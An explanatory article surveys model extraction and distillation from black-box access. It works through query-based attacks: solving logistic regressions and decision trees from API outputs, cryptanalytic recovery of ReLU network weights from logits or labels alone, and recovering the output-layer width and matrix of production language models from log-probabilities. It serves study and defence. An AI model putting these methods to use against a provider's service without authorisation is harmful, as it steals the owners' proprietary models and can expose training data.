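# Model extraction and distillation from black-box access

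## What it means to copy a model by querying it

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, an email or a question, and returns an output, such as a category or a written answer. For a given input, the output depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. We write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with parameters θ on the input x. A simple classifier may have a few dozen parameters, while a large language model may have hundreds of billions.

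Many owners let others use a model without giving them its parameters, θ. The model runs on the owner's computers, and customers reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Customers then have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the parameters or the training data. An input together with its output is a query. Model extraction means using queries to build a copy of the model, or to recover its parameters, without the owner's help. The model being copied is called the target. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) demonstrated extraction on commercial prediction services, using models they had trained there themselves.

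Distillation is closely related to model extraction and means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In the narrow sense, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, but the term is also used more broadly to include learning from the teacher's text alone. Developers routinely distil their own models. Distillation becomes unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms or access rules. Some companies call this a "distillation attack", but others dispute the name.

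People copy models for different reasons. Some want to stop paying for queries, or to compete with the original, as American AI companies accused Chinese ones of doing in 2026. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call this theft and distinguish it from reconnaissance, where the copy is a means to something else. A spammer, for example, can study a copy of a filter to write messages that the original will let through. A copy can also reveal facts about the training data. Tramèr and colleagues point out that some types of model contain training examples, so anyone who extracts the model gets those too. Owners also copy their own models to get smaller ones that are cheaper to run, which is the use Hinton and colleagues described for distillation in 2015. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers,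 lists a setting that stores a model's answers for use in the company's distillation product.

### Early work

Researchers studied learning from queries long before anyone sold access to a model. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, asked how a learner could identify an unknown set by querying an oracle, a source that always answers correctly. In a membership query, the learner names an element and finds out whether it belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole set and gets back a yes or a counterexample. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford, *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, prove that Angluin's L* algorithm can exactly identify a finite automaton (a simple machine that accepts or rejects strings of symbols) with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the machine's size and the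 length of the counterexamples. Some sets take far more queries. If the unknown set contains just one of the 2ⁿ binary strings of length n, each query may rule out only one candidate, so the learner can need 2ⁿ − 1 queries. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried a neural network in order to understand it. Their program, TREPAN, had the network classify as many made-up examples as it needed and built a decision tree, a readable chain of tests, that gave similar answers. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who queries a spam filter in order to evade it. The spammer sends test messages to an account behind the filter, sees which ones are blocked, and looks for a message that gets through with as few changes as possible, which doesn't require a perfect copy of the filter.

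### What an interface returns

A membership query returns one bit, yes or no. Interfaces to real models often return far more than that, and the copier's chance of success depends heavily on how much information they return.

Most classifiers first compute a raw score for each possible class, called a logit. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p that sum to one:

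pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

To turn logits into probabilities, a classifier raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by their total. Suppose it gives a photograph the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their total is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five interfaces by how much of this calculation each one exposes.

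| Interface | What comes back for the photograph |
|---|---|
| Chosen label | cat |
| Label with its probability | cat 0.665 |
| Top few probabilities (here two) | cat 0.665, dog 0.245 |
| All probabilities | cat 0.665, dog 0.245, fox 0.090 |
| Logits | cat 2, dog 1, fox 0 |

A model's single chosen answer is a hard label, and its full set of probabilities is a soft label. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) state in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a hard label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, which is one bit for a spam filter and just under ten for a classifier with 1,000 classes. This bound applies to a single response and does not by itself determine how many responses a full copy would take.

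Probabilities can carry far more information, since each is a number with many digits. They show how close the decision was and which wrong answers came near. Logits also show their overall level, which can't be recovered from probabilities because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. A copier who sees all the probabilities can still work out the differences between logits. For example, the gap between the cat and dog logits is the natural logarithm of 0.665/0.245, or about 1.

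Chatbots add a sixth kind of interface, which returns only text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is in effect a hard label from a very large set of classes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 16.6 bits, so a 500-token answer can carry at most about 8,300. Real answers carry much less because most tokens are easy to guess from the ones before, but a page of text still carries much more information than a yes or no.

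Current services mix these interfaces. OpenAI offers the log probabilities of output tokens as an option, but support varies by model. A thread on the company's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message that some GPT-5 models return: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before giving a final answer. Anyone copying a model with this restriction has only its text output to work from.

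### Two routes to a copy

One way to copy a model is to solve for its parameters. If a model has a single input and the form f(x) = wx + b, querying it at x = 0 gives b and querying it at x = 1 gives w + b, so two queries recover the model exactly. The copier needs to know the form of the function, and the method works best with precise numerical outputs. Neural networks are much harder to copy this way because they stack many layers of such formulas with a non-linear step between them. Biswas and colleagues warn that even numerical outputs do not reduce a deep network to ordinary linear regression. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) judge complete recovery impractical for language models with billions of parameters, though a copier may still recover parts.

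The other route is to train a student on collected answers. The copier picks inputs, records what the target returns for each, and trains a second model on the pairs. This needs no knowledge of the target's internal form, and the student can have a different design and size. Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the student's outputs lie from the recorded ones. A common choice is cross-entropy:

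H(y, p) = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ

Here y is the recorded label, written as a list of probabilities, and p is the student's list. The formula gives the negative sum of the logarithms of the student's probabilities, each weighted by the recorded probability for that class.

Suppose the student currently gives the photograph 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for fox. If the copier has only the hard label "cat", then y is (1, 0, 0) and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69 with natural logarithms. This loss approaches zero as the student becomes certain that the picture shows a cat. If the copier has the target's soft label (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), the loss is about 0.89, and it reaches its minimum of 0.83 only when the student gives exactly those three probabilities. The student therefore also learns from a single query that the cat looks somewhat like a dog.

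For language models, the same sum runs over every token of the answer. The copier usually starts with an existing model. Supervised fine-tuning trains that model further on example inputs and the outputs it should give, and in a copying effort the target's answers serve as those outputs. Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and the training process rewards the good ones.

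### What counts as a good copy

Papers on extraction report similar-looking numbers for different measures of how good a copy is. Capability is how well the copy does the task, judged against correct answers (Jagielski and colleagues call it accuracy). Fidelity is how often or how closely the copy's outputs match the target's, including its mistakes. Functional equivalence, the strictest of the three, means the copy gives the same output as the target on every input.

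In a hypothetical two-class test of 100 inputs, the target classifies 90 correctly. Copy A differs from the target on two inputs, both of which the target classified correctly. Copy B correctly classifies 84 of the 90 inputs the target got right and 8 of the 10 it got wrong.

| | Where the target was right (90) | Where the target was wrong (10) | Capability | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | right on 88 | right on 0 | 88 | 98 |
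| Copy B | right on 84 | right on 8 | 92 | 86 |

Copy B is more accurate than the target but is the worse replica. It agrees with the target on the 84 inputs that both classify correctly and on the 2 that both get wrong, because with two classes there is only one possible wrong answer. With more classes, both models could be wrong and still disagree, which could lower fidelity further.

A copy's accuracy and its agreement with the original model also differ in real measurements, so neither can substitute for the other. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, a tree extracted from a network that recognises promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins) was right on 87.6% of test examples and agreed with the network on 85.7%. A tree extracted from a heart-disease network was right on only 81.8% but agreed with the network on 94.1%.

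Whether capability or fidelity matters depends on the copier's purpose. Someone who wants a cheap substitute cares about capability and would prefer a copy without the target's mistakes. A spammer who copies a spam filter to test messages needs fidelity, because a message that gets past the copy is useless if the real filter catches it.

Capability is also much easier to get. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of house-number photographs that was 97.4% accurate. With answers to only 250 queries, and a training method that also used unlabelled photographs, their copy reached 95.8%. Training on the 250 answers alone gave 79.3%. The unlabelled photographs came from the target's own training set, which favoured the copier, but the result still shows that a few queries can be enough to get close to the target's accuracy when the copier has suitable data.

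High fidelity was harder to achieve. In another experiment, on small pictures of clothing, the same researchers gave the copier as much help as they could, including the details of the target's training and its random choices, which were the initial parameter values and the order of the examples. The copies still agreed with the target on no more than 93.7% of test pictures. The researchers attributed the remaining disagreement to tiny irregularities in the arithmetic of graphics processors. When the random choices differed, agreement was 93.4%. On inputs of pure random noise, agreement fell to 65.7% with the same random choices and 60.2% with different ones. These percentages come from one small dataset and will differ for other targets, but the cause is general. Training involves chance, so two runs can produce models that disagree on inputs where the training data don't determine the answer.

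Functional equivalence is therefore a goal for copiers who solve for parameters, but even they cannot recover the target's exact parameters. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Reordering the units within a layer, along with their weights, also leaves the outputs unchanged. A copier cannot distinguish these networks by querying them, so the best it can do is find one that behaves identically to the target.

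Even reaching that family can be infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that return zero everywhere except in one tiny region of the input space. If each input feature can take p values and the network has 3k hidden units, the copier may need on the order of pᵏ queries to find the region. For image pixels p is 256, so with k = 10 the copier may need about 10²⁴ queries. Angluin found the same difficulty with a single hidden string. This is the worst case, and networks trained for real tasks need not look like this.

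Researchers who recover parameters usually judge their results by a looser standard. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) uses (ε, δ)-functional equivalence, which allows the outputs of the copy and the target to differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. Setting both to zero restores the strict definition, which the paper's idealised method meets only if arithmetic is assumed to be infinitely precise.

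## Solving for a model's exact parameters

Logistic regression is one of the most common ways to sort inputs into two classes, and one of the easiest models to copy exactly. The model multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight, and b is the bias. A copier who sees the probability p can calculate w·x + b, because it equals the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Each returned probability gives one linear equation in the weights and the bias. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough if no query's equation follows from the others.

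Suppose the model has two features, with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5. Three queries recover it:

| Query | Probability returned | Logarithm of p/(1 − p) | What the copier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | the bias is 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The logarithms in the table come from the unrounded probabilities. A copier who sees the probabilities only to the three digits shown would get weights of 2.000 and −0.996 and a bias of 0.498, which are close but not exact.

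Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on logistic regressions trained on several public datasets. The copies chose the same class as the targets on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, a copy would have cost less than ten cents. No query depends on the answer to an earlier one, so the copier can send them all in one batch. The number of queries also doesn't depend on the amount of training data. The attack threatened services that trained models cheaply and recovered the cost through prediction fees.

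With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and bias, and the softmax combines them, so the equations are no longer linear and no formula solves them directly. The copier starts from a guess and adjusts it until the outputs match, which amounts to training a model of the same form as the target on soft labels. For multiclass logistic regression this works reliably because, with a small penalty on large weights, the loss has only one minimum. One query per unknown gave a perfect match on all the datasets tested.

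A neural network with a hidden layer is harder to extract, because adjusting the copy's parameters can lead to a wrong solution. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknown parameters. The copy matched the target on 94.3% of inputs drawn uniformly at random after 1,112 queries, 97.2% after 2,225 and 99.99% after 11,125, or five queries per parameter.

Some models, such as kernel logistic regression, contain training examples. Kernel logistic regression scores an input by comparing it with these examples, so the examples are unknowns in the equations, along with the weights. The researchers built such a model around 20 images of handwritten digits and solved 50,000 equations for its 1,490 unknowns. The solution included recognisable versions of the stored images. They also copied a face-recognition model for 40 people with about 41,000 queries and reconstructed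 all 40 faces from the copy. An earlier method that queried the original model throughout would have needed about 800,000 queries.

### Decision trees and commercial services

A decision tree puts an input through a chain of tests until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence value. The output is constant within each leaf and jumps between leaves, so there are no equations to solve. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the confidence value to identify which leaf an input had reached. The value has many digits, so two leaves seldom have the same one.

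A decision tree that assesses loan applications might return a confidence of 0.8734 for an applicant aged 40 and 0.6120 for the same applicant at 20. The different confidences show that the two inputs reached different leaves, so some test on age separates them. The copier tries 30, then 25 or 35, and keeps halving the gap until it finds the threshold. Repeating this for every feature reveals all the conditions that lead to the first leaf. Each new leaf becomes another starting point, and the search ends when no unexplored leaves remain. BigML, a company that sold predictions, also accepted queries with some features missing, so the copier could work down from the top of the tree, filling in one feature at a time to see which one the next test used.

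The researchers tried both methods on live services, equation solving on Amazon and path-finding on BigML:

| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adults' incomes | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
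| BigML | Decision tree | A survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All four copies matched their targets on 100% of tested inputs. The digits model has ten classes and 64 features, which makes 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns, one for each query. The experiment showed that the interfaces returned enough information to copy a model, though the researchers copied only their own models, not customers'. They told the affected companies in February 2016.

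Even if a service returns only the label as a defence, a copier can search for the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. Given two inputs with different labels, the copier tests the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still differ, and repeats. Twenty queries locate the boundary to within about a millionth of the distance between the two inputs. For a logistic regression, w·x + b equals zero on the boundary, so each point found there again gives a linear equation. Tramèr and colleagues used this approach to extend Lowd and Meek's method for spam filters, and also tested a method that chooses new queries by learning from earlier answers. Their copies agreed with the targets on more than 99% of the input space but needed up to 100 times as many queries as extraction from confidence scores. At 2016 prices, that raised the cost of a copy from ten cents to a few dollars.

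### Kinks in a ReLU network

For networks with several layers, a different method uses the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Each neuron computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. The neuron is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. As long as no neuron changes state, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. When a neuron switches, the slope changes abruptly, so the kinks in the function show where neurons switch.

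A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows how this works:

f(x) = 3·max(0, x − 2) − 2·max(0, x − 5)

Below x = 2 the output is zero. Between 2 and 5 it follows the line 3x − 6, and above 5 it follows x + 4. The slope rises by 3 at the first kink and falls by 2 at the second, and these changes are the weights the network gives to its two neurons. A copier can find a kink without querying that exact point. The queries f(3) = 3 and f(4) = 6 give the line 3x − 6, while f(6) = 10 and f(7) = 11 give x + 4. The lines meet at x = 5. A further query there returns 9, which matches both lines and supports the guess that there is a single kink between x = 4 and x = 6.

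With two inputs, a neuron switches along a line, and with three it switches across a plane. The neuron's weights set the tilt of this boundary. To read them, the copier takes a point x on the boundary and compares small steps in opposite directions. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, write the comparison as

f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x)

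where δ is the step. On a straight stretch the result is zero. At the kink at x = 5 in the example, a step of 1 gives 10 + 6 − 18 = −2.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 3 and −4. A small step along the first input gives a result proportional to 3, and the same step along the second gives 4 on the same scale. Taking both steps together gives 1, because the two effects partly cancel. If the weights had the same sign, it would give 7. The copier now knows that the weights are in the ratio 3 to −4, but not how large they are or which one is negative.

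The copier needs to find the factor's sign but not its size, because the next layer's weights can make up for any positive factor. For example, max(0, x − 2) and max(0, 2 − x) both have a kink at 2 where the slope rises by 1, but the first is active to the right of the kink and the second to the left. If the copier picks the wrong one, every later layer receives the wrong values. A layer of 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴ combinations of signs, far too many to try.

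The copier recovers the network one layer at a time. A first-layer neuron's boundary runs straight across the whole input space, but a second-layer neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses a first-layer boundary, because the linear formula for the neuron's input changes there. After recovering the first layer, the copier can easily compute the second layer's inputs for any input to the network. Measured in those values, the second-layer boundaries are flat, so the same procedure works again, although any error in one layer carries into the next.

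### From raw scores to labels alone

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov turned these ideas into an attack on networks with any number of hidden layers in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). The title refers to code-breaking. Like a neural network, a block cipher, the usual tool for encrypting data, alternates linear and non-linear steps that depend on secret numbers. A ReLU network is easier to attack in one respect, because it responds exactly linearly to a small enough change in its input, whereas a cipher scrambles even the smallest change.

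The 2020 attack needed the network's logits. *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the attack recovered weights up to sign using a number of queries polynomial in the network's size, but found the signs by trying combinations, which takes exponential time. Canales-Martínez and colleagues, at Eurocrypt 2024, replaced this search with a polynomial-time test called the "neuron wiggle". The copier nudges the input so that the target neuron's sum moves slightly above and then slightly below zero, and compares how much the logits change. The neuron passes the nudge to later layers only when its sum is above zero, because the ReLU blocks it otherwise. Other neurons also respond to the nudge, so the copier repeats the test at many points.

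In practice the attack still stalled after about three hidden layers. One reason was that kinks from deeper layers looked like they came from the layer under attack. *Navigating the Deep*, presented at Eurocrypt 2026, dealt with this and other problems and extended practical extraction to eight hidden layers. It also carried out the whole attack on trained networks.

If the interface returns only labels, the copier can't see slopes at all, only where the label changes. But the decision boundary of a ReLU network has kinks too. It consists of flat panels that meet at folds, and a fold appears where the boundary crosses a point at which some neuron switches. The first labels-only attack, in 2024, took exponential time. At Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini and colleagues presented one whose cost they put at polynomial. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really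 Polynomial?*, describe how it collects folds:

1. The copier picks two random inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the segment between them to find a point on the decision boundary.
2. A second search finds another boundary point close by, and the copier walks in a straight line through the two.
3. When the line leaves the boundary, the panel has ended, and the copier marks the fold.
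4. On each side of the fold, the copier shifts the input slightly along one feature at a time and searches for the boundary again. The distances give the tilt of each panel.
5. The fold is the set of points where the two panels, extended if necessary, meet.

With three input features, a fold is a straight line and a first-layer neuron's boundary is a plane containing that line. Many planes contain any one line, so it takes two different folds from the same neuron to determine its plane. The tilt of that plane gives the neuron's weights up to scale and sign. The copier doesn't know which folds come from the same neuron, but can test pairs by checking whether they lie in one plane, since two unrelated lines in space rarely do.

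Testing pairs of folds is slow because a million folds make about 500 billion pairs. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) quote the 2025 paper's statement that its proof of concept left out the time for this step, which would have taken weeks if done naively. Chen and colleagues instead use the two panels at each fold to estimate the neuron's weights, then group the folds whose estimates point the same way. For 2,000 folds this took about a minute, compared with roughly 847 hours for the older method. They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, from labels alone. These layers slide small grids of weights across a picture. Recovering them took about 2.1 billion queries and under 13 hours.

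Finding the signs from labels proved harder still. The copier can't see how the logits change when it nudges the input, so the 2025 method moves along the decision boundary in both directions from a fold and measures how far it gets before a neuron in a later layer switches. This should happen sooner on the active side, where changes in the target neuron reach later layers, so each fold provides one vote on the sign. Tang and colleagues tested the method on a network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on small colour photographs, and found that only 52% to 57% of votes were right. Even combined with an algebraic method, and with 1,000 folds tried per neuron, it got 43 of the 512 signs wrong. The votes for some of the wrong signs were fairly confident, so rechecking only the doubtful ones wouldn't catch every error. Tang and colleagues estimate that fixing the errors could take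 2⁵² guesses.

Their alternative compares the two panels at each fold directly, without walking. Together with the algebraic method, it found all 512 signs. In this test, however, they gave the method the earlier layers and the unsigned weights, and computed the panels' tilts from the network's parameters. The result shows that one step of the attack can work on a deep network, but it is not a complete extraction.

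### Neurons that never switch

A more basic objection to the claim of polynomial complexity is that the attack finds a neuron only by observing it switch between active and inactive, and some neurons hardly ever switch. Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, on images of digits and clothes, then fed them random inputs and recorded how often each neuron was active. For the neurons in each layer that came closest to being always active or always inactive, the chance of seeing the rarer state fell exponentially with depth.

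They also collected a million folds and found that the number belonging to a given neuron was proportional to 2p(1 − p), the chance that two random inputs put the neuron in different states, where p is the probability that the neuron is active. This chance is 0.5 for a neuron that is active half the time and about 0.000002 for one that is active on all but one input in a million, so the copier would need about 250,000 times as many folds to see the second neuron equally often. If the rarest switches become exponentially rarer with each layer, the work needed to find them grows exponentially too.

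A copier can ignore neurons that are always inactive, since they contribute nothing. But an always-active neuron affects every later layer, so leaving it out causes errors in the weights recovered there. Ito and colleagues showed this by withholding one such neuron in the ninth layer and then recovering weights in the tenth. Using more folds reduced the error at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Errors were smaller in wider networks, but this doesn't help much if the copier can't choose the target's width.

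Their solution, cross-layer extraction, uses the fact that a ReLU has no effect on a neuron that is always active. Such a neuron computes a linear formula, which merges with the formulas in the next layer. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and a neuron computes h = max(0, 2x + 10), which is always active. A neuron in the next layer computes max(0, 3h − 33). Substituting h turns this into max(0, 6x − 3), which has a kink at x = 0.5. The copier can find that kink and reproduce the second neuron's behaviour without learning the weights 2 and 3 separately. When a layer has several always-active neurons, the copier can recover combinations of their weights but not the individual neurons.

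Ito and colleagues tested this on three networks whose fourth layers had 1, 2 and 13 always-active neurons. Each time, the method found the right number of neurons, and the recovered combinations matched the true ones almost perfectly. The copy can still give the wrong output on an input that switches a neuron it treats as fixed. Such inputs are rare in the random distribution that the copier samples from, but they may be more common among the inputs real users send. The method avoids exponential computation by accepting equivalence on almost all random inputs instead of on every input.

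### A complete attack using only labels

In September 2026, the same three researchers combined the steps into a complete attack. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) extracted trained networks with several hidden layers using only labels. The team behind the 2025 attack had recently done the same for a toy network, but they had constructed its weights by hand in a way that made the signs easy to find.

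The new method for finding signs needs no extra queries, because it reuses the tilts of the two panels at each fold. Write each tilt as a vector at right angles to its panel. The two vectors are related by

v_on = v_off + β·w

where v_on belongs to the side on which the neuron is active, v_off belongs to the other side, and w is the direction of the neuron's weights as seen from the input. The number β measures how strongly the neuron influences the choice between the two classes at that fold. It can be positive or negative and varies from fold to fold. As a result, v_on sometimes points noticeably towards w and sometimes noticeably away from it, while v_off is usually closer to a right angle with it. The copier measures how closely each vector lines up with w, ignoring whether it points towards or away, and repeats this over many folds. The side with the stronger alignment overall is the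 active one.

Ito and colleagues calculated that, under idealised assumptions, about 45 folds per neuron should be enough. Trained networks break one of these assumptions because many of their neurons point in similar directions, so v_off can line up with w by chance. The method corrects for this by giving less weight to crowded directions.

To test sign recovery alone, the researchers used a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, and took 50 folds per neuron. Their method got 506 of 510 signs right in the second to fifth layers, and a further geometric check corrected the other four. The boundary-walking method got 337 right from the same folds. The researchers supplied the exact unsigned weights and earlier layers, so they did not extract this network from scratch.

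The complete attack had no such help, and it produced false neurons. Two folds at the edges of the same panel always lie in one plane, even when different neurons made them, so a panel can pass the pair test as if it were a neuron. Folds made by a later layer can also line up by chance. Ito and colleagues discard a candidate neuron if its direction matches the panels next to its folds. For each remaining candidate, they predict where else it should fold the decision boundary and query the model there to check.

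Some weights were also hard to detect. If a neuron in the previous layer is inactive at every point the copier has examined, its connection to the target neuron has no visible effect. The researchers searched for folds where the earlier neuron was active. When they found none, they used their cross-layer method to recover the weight from the next layer.

The targets each had 784 inputs, ten outputs and 16 neurons per hidden layer, which makes roughly 14,000 parameters.

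| Training pictures | Hidden layers | Queries | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Clothes | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Clothes | 6 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

The attack recovered every neuron except those that were inactive on at least 99% of random inputs. After allowing for differences in the neurons' order and scale, the distance between each recovered hidden neuron's list of weights and the true list was at most 0.00001. The agreement figures come from 100,000 inputs of Gaussian noise, so the copies behave like the targets across a broad range of inputs, but agreement on actual pictures could be higher or lower.

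Almost all the queries went into collecting folds. The researchers gathered 20,000 for each four-layer network and 400,000 for each six-layer one, so two extra layers increased the number of queries about twentyfold. The larger networks took about 7.5 million queries per parameter, while Tramèr and colleagues needed one per parameter for a multiclass logistic regression model that returned probabilities. At Google's minimum price in 2016, 106 billion queries would have cost about $53 million, whereas training a network of this size on a home computer costs almost nothing. The attack is not a practical way to steal a trained deep network, but it is evidence that labels alone can reveal the network's parameters.

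### Agreement without recovery

Close agreement between a copy's outputs and the target's doesn't show that the copier has found the target's parameters. Biswas and colleagues demonstrated this with a network of 56 hidden neurons in four layers, trained to sort artificial clusters of points. Their method recovered the weight directions of only 29 neurons, including one in the third layer and none in the fourth. On average across the layers, about 35% of the recovered directions had the right sign, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. They then trained the rest of the copy on the target's labels, and the copy agreed with the target on 100% of test inputs.

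The clusters were easy to tell apart, so many different networks could have sorted them perfectly. The researchers had also used the test inputs to decide when to stop training. In 40 further runs on the two smallest kinds of network, with 5,000 inputs kept entirely separate, agreement ranged from 98.9% to 99.9%. On colour photographs, a much harder task, two copies agreed with their targets only 56% and 58% of the time. The method also read gradients, hidden values and correct weights that a real copier would not have, so it wasn't a true black-box attack. Even with that help, the copier matched the labels without finding the network, so researchers have to compare the weights themselves, as Ito and colleagues did, to show that an attack has recovered parameters.

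### Why the method stays far from language models

The labels-only attacks on fully connected ReLU networks generally assume that the copier knows how many layers and neurons the target has and can submit any real numbers as input, and that the target calculates with high precision. Nearly all of these assumptions fail for a language model, which also isn't a plain ReLU network.

Not knowing the architecture is the smallest obstacle. Liu and colleagues regard the problem as settled for fully connected networks and also solved it for convolutional ones. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, so most of its weights are zero. The pattern of zeros in the recovered weights reveals the size and spacing of the patches. Their method identified the architecture of every network they tested, whether the interface returned logits or labels. They have not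 shown that it works for language models.

The need for arbitrary inputs is much harder to avoid, because the copier must move the input by tiny amounts to locate a kink. Even ordinary image services often accept only 256 brightness levels per pixel, so halving the search range about eight times uses up all the available values. With a language model, the copier can replace the token "cat" with "dog" but cannot choose an input halfway between them.

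Limited precision adds to the problem, because small errors grow from layer to layer. When Chen and colleagues recovered part of a network with four hidden layers from labels alone, the largest error in the weights was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the first layer and 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ in the third, nearly 300 times larger. This growth did no harm because the initial error was so small. Many providers run language models in arithmetic of 16 bits or fewer, which keeps only about three significant digits, so rounding could hide the changes that a copier needs to measure.

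Language models also lack the flat pieces on which the method depends. Most use attention, which multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so the output curves even when no unit switches. A large language model can also have ten million times as many parameters as the networks that Ito and colleagues extracted, which had about 14,000. The main exception is the last step, where a language model turns its internal values into logits with a single matrix multiplication, so a copier can still recover some information by algebra.

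## Recovering the output layer of production language models

The layers of a language model pass along a list of numbers known as the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies the final hidden vector h by a matrix W, which gives one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

The length of h is the model's width, and it is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. The largest of Meta's 2023 LLaMA models has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its 32,000 logits depend on only 8,192 numbers and can't all vary independently. Two teams separately used this constraint in early 2024. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models and the widths of three more. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated the width of another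 and showed that the same constraint can be used to identify which model produced an output.

### Counting the dimensions

A toy model with five tokens and a width of 2 shows the method. The table gives each token's row of W and its logit for three hidden vectors.

| Token | Row of W | h = (2, 1) | h = (1, 3) | h = (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
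| D | 2, −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| E | −1, 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The third column of logits is the sum of the first two. Any other response from this model is also a linear combination of those two, so all the responses lie in a two-dimensional plane, even though each contains five numbers.

The copier sees only the logits, but can count the hidden dimensions with a singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into independent patterns and gives each one a strength, called its singular value. Suppose the copier stacks ten responses into a table, and their hidden vectors are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The five singular values are 6.32, 3.87, 0, 0 and 0. Two are non-zero, so there are two hidden dimensions.

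In a real model, rounding turns the zeros into small numbers, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the sharpest drop in the singular values. They tested this on six open models and found the width almost exactly for five of them. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768 but appeared to have 757, because at its default precision its hidden vectors used only 757 directions. Storing the weights of LLaMA 7B in 8 or even 4 bits made no meaningful difference, so this method is far less sensitive to precision than the attacks on ReLU networks.

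Commercial interfaces return log-probabilities instead of logits. The softmax produces these by subtracting the same number from every logit in a response. That number varies between responses and isn't a linear function of the hidden vector, so it adds a dimension. Ten lists of log-probabilities from the toy model would have three non-zero singular values.

Finlayson and colleagues remove the extra dimension by subtracting each list's average from its entries. For h = (2, 1), the log-probabilities are −1.925, −2.925, −0.925, −0.925 and −4.925, with an average of −2.325. Subtracting it leaves 0.4, −0.6, 1.4, 1.4 and −2.6, the same values the copier would get by subtracting from the original logits their own average.

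### From the width to the matrix

The same decomposition also gives the copier a version of W, but with its columns mixed together. The copier recovers WG, where G is an unknown invertible matrix. No query can remove this uncertainty, because

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

For example, doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every hidden vector leaves all the logits unchanged. The layers below could produce the halved numbers if their weights were different. Many models also rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length, which rules out most choices of G. Carlini and colleagues prove that even then W can be known only up to a rotation, and their practical method doesn't narrow W down that far.

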